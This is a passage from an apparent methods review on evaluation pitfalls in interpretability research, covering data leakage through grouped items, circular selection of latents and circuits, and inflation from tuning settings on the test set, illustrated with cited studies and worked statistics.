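| 100 firings on average | 100 | 1 billion |

The number of firings needed depends on the claim. If a description fits 80% of a latent's firings, the standard error of an estimate of that rate is about 13 percentage points with 10 firings and about 4 with 100.

These figures are optimistic because a latent for a rare topic tends to fire several times in the same document. If it fires in bursts of five, 30 million tokens give only a 45% chance of seeing it once or more, and all five firings come from the same context. Researchers should count documents as well as tokens.

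A billion held-out tokens is less than 1% of what the GPT-4o dictionary trained on. Web text is plentiful, so the main requirement is the compute to run the model over it. The researcher can store only the passages on which the chosen latents fire, rather than every activation. Searching for passages likely to trigger a latent takes less compute, but it changes the mix of text, so the results no longer measure how often the latent fires wrongly in ordinary use.

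If even that is impractical, researchers should list rare latents as unscored. If they silently drop these latents from an average, the result describes only the dictionary's common latents. Researchers can still use training passages to suggest what a rare latent responds to, as long as they don't present the match with those passages as a test of the suggestion.

### Circuits and the four splits of MIB

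Circuits have a similar problem, because researchers choose a circuit's connections using a set of prompts. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They used 500 prompts to find the circuit and 500 to measure its faithfulness. Because every prompt follows the same pattern, the score supports claims about new events and years in that pattern, but not about other wordings.

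MIB, the circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, goes further with its four splits. The table gives the number of prompts in each.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
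| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| School science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

For the name task, Mueller and colleagues started with 43 sentence templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. They divided these into four non-overlapping groups and generated each split from a different group. The private test set therefore contains names and objects that don't appear in any of the public data. A circuit that worked only for "Mary" and "John" would do badly on it.

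The circuits did about as well on the new names. Mueller and colleagues tested one of the strongest methods in the benchmark, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients averaged over several steps between the original prompt and an altered one. They measured how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect match. On the public test set, the distances were 0.03 for GPT-2, 0.02 for Qwen-2.5, 0.04 for Gemma-2 and 0.01 for Llama-3.1. The distances on the private test set were the same to two decimal places.

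The private set mainly guards against repeated use of the public one. Comparing results on the two sets doesn't measure the gap between scores on fitting data and held-out data, because the public test names were also absent from the training prompts. To measure that gap, a researcher would have to score the circuits on the training prompts as well.

The smallest splits also support only limited conclusions. There are 50 test prompts on colours, so each contributes 2% of the average. A simpler gradient method scored 0.07 on the public set and 0.12 on the private one for Qwen-2.5, while another method scored 0.30 and 0.24. Because the scores shifted in both directions, the differences look more like noise than leakage.

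A private test set protects a comparison only if every method is scored on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition in which entrants uploaded circuits or importance scores and the organisers ran them on private prompts. According to the caption of its table of distances, all results are from the private test set. But the figures for the older methods match the ones that Mueller and colleagues reported for the public set and differ from their private ones. For one method on Qwen-2.5, the table gives the public distance of 0.18 instead of the private distance of 0.24. The comparison between new and old methods therefore appears to mix the two sets. Most of the public and private figures are close, so the ranking may well hold, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods deserve little weight.

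### Test items that share a person with the training data

Even a split without a single duplicate can leak if its items come in families. Suppose a dataset has 100 people with five questions about each, and a researcher assigns 80% of the questions to training at random. A test question has four siblings, questions about the same person, and each lands in the test set with a probability of about 0.2. The chance that at least one of them is in the training data is

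$$1 - 0.2^4 = 0.9984$$

So over 99.8% of test questions have a sibling in training. The expected number of people whose five questions are all in the test set is $100 \times 0.2^5$, or about 0.03. The test almost never includes a new person, so its score gives little evidence about new people. Having fewer questions per person reduces the overlap slowly. With three per person, 96% of test questions still have a sibling in training, and with two, 80% do.

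Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured how this can affect a score. They studied methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers, using ScientistQA, a dataset in which the model chooses between two people based on facts about them. One subset contains only questions for which a separate check showed that the model knew the relevant facts. For Llama-3.1 8B, this subset has 1,077 questions in 335 groups that share a person.

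Tong and colleagues compared two detectors. The first is a probe, a small neural network that predicts from the model's activations whether the answer is correct. The second removes words from the question, records how the model's preference between the two people shifts, and trains a classifier mainly on those shifts and on compressed activations. They scored both detectors with a grouped split, which keeps all questions about a person on the same side of the split, and again with an ordinary random split.

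On the questions whose facts the model had learned, the probe's AUC was 0.730 with the grouped split and 0.904 with the random one. On the full dataset, it was 0.646 with the grouped split and 0.810 with the random one. The word-removal detector's AUC was only 0.006 and 0.025 higher with the random split.

The comparison between the methods therefore depends heavily on how the data is split. On the first set of questions, the word-removal detector leads by about 0.18 under the grouped split and by about 0.01 under the random one. A reader who saw only the results from the random split would probably prefer the probe, which needs far less computation.

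Tong and colleagues point out that the test procedure changed along with the split. For the grouped scores, they divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, whereas the random scores came from separate single test sets. They therefore say only that the increase is compatible with overlap between people. The change in procedure probably explains little of the increase, since both procedures test on a fifth of the data at a time and average over several random seeds, but only a rerun using the same procedure for both splits would confirm this.

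The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. In its table, the probe's grouped scores are 0.765 and 0.626, which makes the increases 0.14 and 0.18 instead of 0.17 and 0.16. The table shows similar increases for Mistral and Qwen models, and in two of those four comparisons the probe scores higher than the word-removal detector on the random split. But according to the text, nobody completed the comparison for those models, so these rows are weak evidence.

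Another experiment in the paper supports the grouped score. Tong and colleagues trained the probe on ScientistQA, froze it and tested it on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Its AUC was 0.753, close to the grouped score of 0.730 and far below the 0.904 from the random split. The new questions differ in subject and in how often the model is right, so the agreement could be partly luck. Still, the grouped split gave a much better estimate than the random split of how the probe would do on unfamiliar people.

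### How a leak can lower a score

Shared families can raise or lower a score, depending on their labels. Let $a$ be the probability that two items from the same family have the same label. If a probe has learned only to recognise families, then for a test item with one sibling in the training data, it predicts the sibling's label and is right with probability $a$. The leak therefore raises accuracy if labels within a family tend to agree ($a > 0.5$) and lowers it if they tend to differ ($a < 0.5$).

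The probe for memory conflicts in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* is the extreme case. Its dataset, NQ-Swap, pairs each question and passage with a version in which a wrong answer replaces the correct one. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so $a$ is 0. The probe's accuracy at layer 8 was therefore only 0.244 when a random split separated the two versions, compared with 0.56 when the researcher kept them on the same side of the split.

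An activation from such a pair has two parts. One part reflects the question and passage, which are almost the same for both twins, and the other reflects whether there is a conflict. In symbols, the twins of example $i$ are roughly

$$x_i^{+} = s_i + \delta, \qquad x_i^{-} = s_i - \delta$$

Here $s_i$ is the part the twins share and $\delta$ is the effect of the conflict. If only $x_i^{+}$ is in the training data, the probe can fit its label by associating $s_i$ with "conflict". This probe could easily learn such associations because an activation has thousands of entries and there were only 852 activations in all. When it is then tested on $x_i^{-}$, which also contains $s_i$, it gives the wrong answer. If both twins are in the training data, $s_i$ appears equally with both labels and doesn't help predict them, so the probe has to rely on $\delta$.

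With an 80/20 split, about 80% of test items would have their twin in the training data. A probe that relied entirely on the shared part would get all of these wrong and half of the rest right, for an accuracy of 0.10. The observed accuracy of 0.244 is between that and chance, as expected if the probe used both parts.

The leak lowers some layers' scores more than others, which matters when choosing a layer. Where the conflict strongly affects the activations, the probe can rely on $\delta$, and the twins lower its score only a little. Where the effect is weak or the shared part is prominent, the score can fall below chance. Two layers that carry the same information about the conflict could therefore get very different scores, and the researcher would pick the one in which individual passages were harder to recognise. The paper concludes that accuracy under a leaky split is no basis for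 choosing a layer.

An earlier version of the study chose its layer using the leaky split and picked layer 20. The researcher wanted to use the probe on a different task, in which a model breaks a biography into claims and sometimes replaces an altered year with the true one. On a controlled comparison of replaced and copied years, the probe's AUC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

The leak does not account for all of this. With the twins kept together, mean accuracy on NQ-Swap was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, so a clean split would also have favoured layer 20 over layer 28. Accuracy on one task was a poor predictor of performance on the other. The 0.98 should also be treated with caution, because the middle 95% of randomly chosen directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 at that layer.

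When a probe scores well below 0.5 on a balanced test set, there is reason to look for twins. Reversing the probe's predictions would raise its score at layer 8 from 0.244 to 0.756, but the reversed probe would work only on test items whose twins were in the training data.

### Choosing what to keep together

Researchers should group the data by whatever they claim is new at test time. If they claim that a probe detects wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, all questions about a person belong on the same side of the split. If they claim only that it works on new questions about the same people, as they might when a company uses the probe on a fixed list of clients, a random split of the questions is right, and a grouped split would make the probe look worse than it is.

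Tong and colleagues grouped questions by person in ScientistQA, by passage in a reading-comprehension dataset and by original problem in a set of mathematics problems. They used an ordinary split for a fourth dataset because each of its questions had its own source. They also fitted every scaling and compression step on the training portion alone, which is necessary to keep test data out of training even when the split is grouped.

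Many items belong to more than one family. If questions that compare two scientists are grouped by the first scientist, the second can still appear in both the training and test data. For data that researchers generate themselves, the best solution is MIB's, which divides the names, objects, places and templates before building the prompts. With existing data, researchers can divide the people and discard any question that pairs a training person with a test person. If 80% of people are on the training side and the questions pair them at random, 64% of the questions involve two training people, 4% involve two test people, and researchers have to discard the remaining 32%.

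Grouping also reduces how much a test set can show. Twenty people with five questions each are 100 questions, but not 100 independent ones. If $m$ is the number of questions per person and $\rho$ the correlation between results for the same person, $n$ questions are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 100 questions are worth about 33. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole people, not single questions. When families are tiny, this changes little. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, 67 positive cases came from 63 people, and for one layer the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.866 to 0.939 when the researcher resampled people and 0.863 to 0.940 when treating every case as independent.

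If the right unit is unclear, it can help to run a simple baseline that ignores the activations and predicts each test item's label from the labels of its siblings in the training data. If the baseline scores above chance, or well below it, the family alone carries information about the label and the random split leaks. The baseline can miss a leak, because a probe may pick up more specific similarities between siblings, so it is also worth scoring the method under each plausible grouping. If two groupings give very different scores, the researcher has to state which kind of new case the claim covers.

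## Choosing prompts, latents and components without looking at the score

Splitting the data carefully doesn't help if a researcher uses all of it to decide which latent, attention head or prompts to report. In the complaints example, a score computed on the emails used in the search is too high, because the search favours latents that happen to match those emails. Choosing items by some quantity and then reporting that quantity from the same data is called circular analysis, or double dipping.

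### Double dipping in neuroscience

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard account of the error of selecting and analysing with the same data. A brain scan records activity in about 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often analyse only the voxels that respond to their experiment. Every measurement contains noise, so this selection favours voxels whose noise happened to agree with the hypothesis. If the researchers then analyse the same scans they used for the selection, they count that noise as signal.

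Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, using scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They picked voxels using all the scans, then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy. Replacing the scans with random numbers gave equivalent results. When they picked the voxels without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task.

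The leak occurred before training, when the test scans were used to help select the classifier's voxels, even though the classifier never trained on those scans. In Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, this is feature selection on all the data.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. They didn't conclude that all these papers' main claims were wrong, because some claims didn't depend on the circular result and some distortions may have been small. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a statistics review, traces warnings about the practice to the 1940s and describes it as still common in science. Neither source estimates how common it is in interpretability research.

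### The best of 16,384 unrelated latents

A dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 latents to choose from, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a researcher uses the same 200 emails, half of them complaints, to compute the correlation between each of 16,384 latents and the complaint label. Suppose also that none of the latents has anything to do with complaints.

For one unrelated latent, the correlation over $n$ emails is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.071 for 200 emails. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the number of latents expected to exceed $z$ standard deviations is $N[1-\Phi(z)]$. Setting this to 1 gives

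$$1-\Phi(z) = \frac{1}{16{,}384}, \qquad z \approx 3.84, \qquad r \approx 3.84 \times 0.071 \approx 0.27$$

So on average, one unrelated latent has a correlation above 0.27. The mean of the largest correlation is slightly higher, because the winner sometimes lies well above the rest. For $N$ independent normal variables with density $\phi$, the expected maximum is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int z\,N\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz \approx 3.97$$

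This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The common shortcut $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is an upper bound and gives 4.41, or 0.31.

Suppose a latent fires on exactly 14 of the 200 emails, and all 14 are complaints. Its correlation with the label is $\sqrt{14/186} \approx 0.27$. If each email is a complaint with probability one half, regardless of the latent, the chance that all 14 are complaints is $1/2^{14}$, or 1 in 16,384.

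An ordinary significance test, which ignores the search, gives a p-value of about 0.0001 for a correlation of 0.27 over 200 emails. But on 200 new emails, the selected latent's expected correlation is zero, with a standard error of 0.07, so the observed correlation will fall between −0.14 and 0.14 about 95% of the time.

The table gives the average best correlation for other numbers of unrelated candidates and prompts. The 784 in the top row is the number of attention heads in Qwen-2.5-7B.

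| Candidates | 60 prompts | 200 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 16,384 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 262,144 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The number of prompts matters much more than the number of candidates, so it makes little difference that real latents often overlap and therefore aren't independent. If the 16,384 latents behaved like only 1,638 independent ones, the best correlation over 200 prompts would still average about 0.24.

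*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a similar mistake. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found voxels that appeared to respond, because they had tested many without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, using random weights. It compares the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was positive. Some of the many combinations of layer and direction had p-values below 0.05, but according to the paper, these results would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests.

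### Explanations tested on the strongest examples

Researchers usually interpret a latent or neuron by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can mislead. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and often began with a date. Sentences from novels suggested a third meaning.

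Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing how each list had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists of the sentences that activated a neuron most, but in only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. They also found one in 27 of 33 lists of the sentences furthest along random directions in BERT's activation space, which would not be expected to have meanings of their own. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections.

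Testing an explanation on new passages won't expose this problem if the new passages are also the strongest ones from the same collection. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scored explanations for more than 500 latents, using 100 passages on which each latent didn't fire and 100 on which it did, ten from each tenth of its activation range. Explanations written from only the strongest passages were better at ruling out passages on which the latent didn't fire, but they missed more of the weaker activations. A test on strong passages alone would not have shown those misses. Explanations written from passages sampled across the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

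SAEBench, the dictionary benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, includes some passages that activate the latent less strongly in its test. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the explainer reads ten of a latent's 12 strongest passages and five others, sampled in proportion to activation. The test uses the remaining two strongest passages, two more sampled ones and ten random ones. An explanation that correctly identifies the two strongest passages and rejects all the random ones, but misses the two sampled ones, still scores 12 out of 14, or 0.86. An explanation that predicts the latent never fires scores 0.71 if none of the random passages activates the latent. The test passages are new to the explainer, but missing the weaker activations lowers the score by at most 0.14.

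Weaker activations also carry information. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* with an intruder test, in which a judge has to pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate a latent. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The other four passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents from a small language model themselves and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Accuracy on the weakest activations was lower but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75%.

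In another test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five passages that all activated the latent, where one came from a different part of the activation range. When four passages were among the strongest activations and one was among the weakest, the model picked correctly 51% of the time. Passages that activate a latent strongly can therefore differ noticeably from those that activate it weakly, so an explanation that fits the strong ones may not fit the weak ones.

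The fix is to draw both the explanation and test examples from the whole activation range. In the version described in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the explainer reads up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the range. The test uses up to 50 activating passages from across the four quarters and 50 on which the latent doesn't fire. A harder version replaces the non-activating passages with ones on which a latent with a similar direction fires instead.

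The right mix of strong and weak activations also depends on the claim. If a monitor raises an alarm only when a latent fires above some threshold, the test should use activations above that threshold. Testing a claim about everything the latent responds to requires weak activations too, and the score should weight each activation level by how often it occurs.

### Keeping only the prompts that work

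Researchers can also choose prompts based on the result. Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 60 of 100 prompts, and the researcher drops the other 40 as poor examples of the task. The circuit now matches the model on all 60 remaining prompts. Rerunning the test on those prompts won't reveal the problem, because the circuit will give the same answers. On 100 new prompts, it would match the model on about 60.

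Leaving out prompts isn't always circular. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts that GPT-2 itself completed validly, a rule that doesn't use the circuit's result. The test for any such rule is whether the researcher could have applied it before building the circuit.

With latents, the filtering is easier to miss. Suppose a latent fires on 50 of 200 emails, and 45 of those are complaints. If the researcher looks only at those 50 emails, the latent seems to detect complaints with 90% accuracy. But if the 200 emails include 100 complaints, the latent misses 55 of them. The 90% figure correctly measures how often an email is a complaint when the latent fires, but not how many of the complaints the latent finds.

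An intervention can also change which responses count toward the score. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested a method that looks for the attention heads behind social bias and removes them. The models had to choose which of two social groups better fitted a description, such as "more trustworthy". A response counted as unfair if it picked a group and as fair if it declined or hedged. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads appeared to cut the rate of unfair responses by 0.127. But 31% of the responses had become impossible to classify, and Alam attributes the drop to broken text. Alam excluded the result under a rule that allowed at most 20% unclassifiable responses in any test.

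Researchers can avoid much of this by reporting every prompt set they tried. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on different variants of a task and reported every score it measured. One of its methods, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters instead of ablating the connections one by one. Of 59 circuits found this way, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3 on test prompts from the variant used to find them, and four scored no better than the fully ablated model. If the paper had reported only the variants with working circuits, the method would have looked much better.

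### Components ranked by noisy scores

Many circuit-finding methods estimate how much each connection affects the model's output, average the estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. A connection near the cutoff is more likely to be kept if noise raises its average, so the chosen connections tend to look more important on those prompts than they really are.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the choice of connections varies. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of each connection for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

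They then used bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set and puts each one back before the next draw. Some prompts appear several times in the new set, and about 37% don't appear at all. They made 100 such sets, found a circuit on each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. If two circuits have $a$ and $b$ connections and share $s$ of them, the index is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either:

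$$J = \frac{s}{a+b-s}$$

The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. The table gives the average for each model and task except GPT-2 on years, which the paper does not tabulate.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
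| Completing a later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of these eight averages reaches it. But some of the circuits were tiny, which makes the index very sensitive to small differences. If two circuits have six connections each and share five, their index is only 0.71.

Circuits were more stable when the researchers generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than under resampling. This may not show that the circuits depend more on the particular sample than on its wording, because the comparison has two problems. First, the average for paraphrasing leaves out verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrasing. Second, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits for names disagreed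 with the full model on 66% of prompts under resampling but only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone shouldn't make such a large difference, so the datasets probably differed in some other way.

These figures show that the choice of connections depends heavily on the sample, which is when selection inflates scores. They don't measure how much a circuit's score is inflated. That would require scoring each circuit on both the prompts used to find it and new ones.

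Circuits can also do the same thing even when the choice of connections is unstable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found 75 circuits for a copying task in five models, using prompts with rarer or more common tokens. The circuits differed in structure but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most prompt types recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The instability therefore undermines the claim "the model uses these particular connections" much more than the claim "these connections are enough to do the task". Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest finding the circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

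Alam's study of bias shows that a chosen set of heads can fail on new questions. The original description of the method was ambiguous, and two reasonable readings agreed on only two of ten heads. Alam chose the heads using 60 questions and tested them on 80 others, where none of the sets reduced the rate of unfair responses. Alam also removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers in each model. The rates of unfair responses then ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, compared with 0.762 and 0.708 for the two unmodified models, so comparing against only one random set could have made the chosen heads look either helpful or harmful.

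### Separating selection from scoring

The simplest fix is to select on one part of the data and score on another. With 200 emails, the researcher could use 100 to choose the best latent and test it on the other 100. If the latents are unrelated to complaints, the best correlation in the first half averages about 0.39, even higher than before. But the researcher reports only the correlation in the second half, where the expected value is 0. This estimate is less precise, because the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.10.

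*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its text for training dictionaries, 20% for selecting latents and 20% for testing them. It also reports failed attempts at ranking the latents. Ranking them by how often they fire picked ones that are almost always on. Ranking them by selectivity picked latents whose main tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for the planned experiment. The final ranking picked 150 latents from the 605 to 1,453 that passed the threshold in each dictionary of 6,144 or 8,192. The paper doesn't present the 100% pass rate among those 150 as a finding, because the procedure guarantees it.

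Some researchers make it harder to look at the test data early. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used a fixed rule based on each question's identifier to assign 202 questions to development, 298 to selection and 1,616 to testing. The researchers wrote down the procedure before reading any test results, and their software prevented them from repeating a finished test run.

When data are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to be redone each time without the part used for testing. The selection also has to be redone when computing bootstrap error bars. Suppose a researcher picks an unrelated latent that has a correlation of 0.28 by chance, keeps it fixed and resamples the 200 emails. The 95% interval will run from about 0.15 to 0.41, wrongly excluding zero. The researcher should search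 for the best latent again in each resample and score it on the emails that the resample left out. The search may pick different latents in different resamples, so the result describes the search procedure rather than a single latent. How often the search picks the same latent is also worth reporting.

Choosing by one quantity and reporting another is a weaker safeguard. Suppose a researcher picks latents by the sum of their average activations on complaints, $\bar{A}$, and on other emails, $\bar{B}$, then reports the difference. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per email, and there are $n_A$ complaints and $n_B$ other emails, then

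$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{A}+\bar{B},\ \bar{A}-\bar{B}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A}-\frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

This is zero only when the two groups are the same size. With 150 complaints and 50 other emails, the selection favours latents with high noise on the smaller group, and the reported difference is too low. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the same warning about brain scans. Researchers who want to use all the data for both steps have to show that the selection doesn't affect the result.

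Papers should also state how many candidates the researchers tried, including any dictionaries, layers or ways of averaging that they dropped. Readers can then judge the result even if the paper has no separate test data. For example, with 16,384 candidates and 200 prompts, the cutoff for a correlation has to be about 0.31 to keep the chance of any false discovery below 5%. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) suggests another method, called knockoffs. The researcher makes an artificial copy of each latent that has the same statistical relationship to the other latents but no link of its own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than its copy by a large enough margin. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported latents.

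### When choosing with the method is legitimate

Good ways to form a hypothesis include searching all the prompts for the latent that fits best, reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and looking for what the prompts on which a circuit works have in common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow any amount of exploration in one part of the data, as long as the researchers don't adjust their choices after looking at the other part.

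Suppose someone reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and guesses that it responds to complaints about late deliveries. They can use those passages to write new emails that differ only in whether the delivery was late. If they fix the latent and the prediction before running the model on the new emails, and then include every email in the result, the original search doesn't bias it.

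## Tuning settings without using the testbed that gives the final score

After settling on the prompts and the latents or components, a researcher still has to choose settings such as the layer a probe reads, the strength of a steering vector or the sparsity of a dictionary. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best, which can inflate the final score in two ways.

One problem is test-set reuse. If a researcher tries 110 combinations of layer and strength on the same 50 prompts and reports the best accuracy, part of that accuracy is luck, as it is when someone picks the best of many latents.

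Oracle selection means choosing a setting by a score that would not be available in real use. On a ground-truth testbed, a researcher can pick the sparsity at which a dictionary recovers the planted features best. Frontier language models have no planted features, so researchers cannot tune a dictionary for them this way, and the testbed score overstates how well the dictionary would perform in real use.

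With unlimited test data, luck would average out and test-set reuse would do no harm. Oracle selection would still be just as misleading, because the problem is the kind of information the researcher used. Researchers can therefore address test-set reuse with fresh test items, but they need another way to tune to avoid oracle selection.

Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy has no separate type for test-set reuse or oracle selection. Test-set reuse seems to be a case of having no test set, because data used for tuning are part of the fitting data. Oracle selection resembles using an illegitimate feature, because it relies on information that a real user would not have.

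### How much luck can add

Let $A_i$ be the true accuracy of setting $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ its accuracy on $n$ test items. If each item's score lies between 0 and 1 and the items are independent, Hoeffding's lemma limits how far an average can stray. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(\hat{A}_i - A_i)}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/8n}$$

Adding this up over $k$ settings and taking logarithms gives

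$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i(\hat{A}_i - A_i)\right] \le \frac{\ln k}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\ln k}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

So, on average, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by at most this amount. The table gives the limit for several cases. The 110 settings are the combinations of 22 layers and five strengths that Hundia and colleagues searched.

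| Settings tried | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 110 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The bound assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest and that the researcher listed the settings before seeing any test scores. The settings don't have to be independent of one another.

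If all 110 settings had a true accuracy of 0.5 and made independent errors, the best would score about 0.68 on 50 items, an inflation of 0.18. The real inflation is usually smaller. At a true accuracy of 0.9, it would be about 0.09, because scores vary less near the top of the scale and can't exceed 1. Errors aren't fully independent either, because neighbouring layers tend to get the same questions right. If the 110 settings behaved like ten independent ones, the inflation at an accuracy of 0.5 would be about 0.11. Inflation also shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the others. If one has a true accuracy of 0.9 and the rest 0.5, it will almost always score highest, and its score will be nearly unbiased.

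The inflation can also exceed the bound if the researcher uses test scores to build new settings. Suppose 110 probes guess at random on yes-or-no questions. The researcher reverses the answers of every probe that got fewer than half right, then takes a majority vote of all 110. The vote will be right about 88% of the time on 50 test questions but only half the time on new ones, an inflation of 0.38. Few people would do this deliberately, but averaging the probes that did best on a test set is a milder form of the same error.

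### Whether the evidence from large contests applies

Good evidence suggests that reusing a test set often does little harm. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress against one held-out set throughout a contest, and a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared scores on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

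The bound predicts roughly this for large test sets. With 10,000 items, even 2,000 trials add at most 0.02 on average, so we can learn little from a contest of that size about a test with 50 prompts, such as MIB's task on colours.

Part of the explanation could still apply here. Contest entries often resemble one another, which reduces the inflation at any test size, and steering vectors from neighbouring layers are probably similar to one another too. But the 110 settings would have to be so similar that they behaved like only two or three independent ones to bring the inflation on 50 items down to 0.05 at an accuracy near 0.5.

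Contests also compare entrants who can all tune against the same data, so some of the luck cancels out in the ranking. Interpretability papers often compare a method with 110 possible settings to a baseline with none, so luck helps only the method. The contest results are therefore reassuring about large, shared test sets, but they don't justify tuning on 50 prompts and reporting the score on the same 50.

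### Steering strengths and layers

Hundia and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their validation and test questions separate. They also looked for a way to shorten the search. For each layer, they measured how well the two kinds of training response separate along the steering vector:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the activations' positions along the vector, for responses with and without the behaviour. Computing $d'$ requires only the training examples. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ required five trials instead of 110 and achieved a median of 83% of the full search's improvement. Choosing among the top three layers required 15 trials and achieved 97%. Running fewer trials also reduces how much luck can inflate the best score. On 50 questions,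 the bound falls from 0.22 for 110 trials to 0.16 for 15.

Hundia and colleagues compared the full search with the three-layer search 60 times, 15 times on multiple-choice questions and 45 times on longer answers. The full search never did worse on the test data. It did better in 34 comparisons, 15 of them by 0.05 or less. If validation scores alone decided the layer, as the paper describes, the full search should have lost some of the close comparisons by chance, because each test set had only 32 to 50 items. This pattern doesn't prove that test scores played a part, but an auditor should read the code that picks the best layer.

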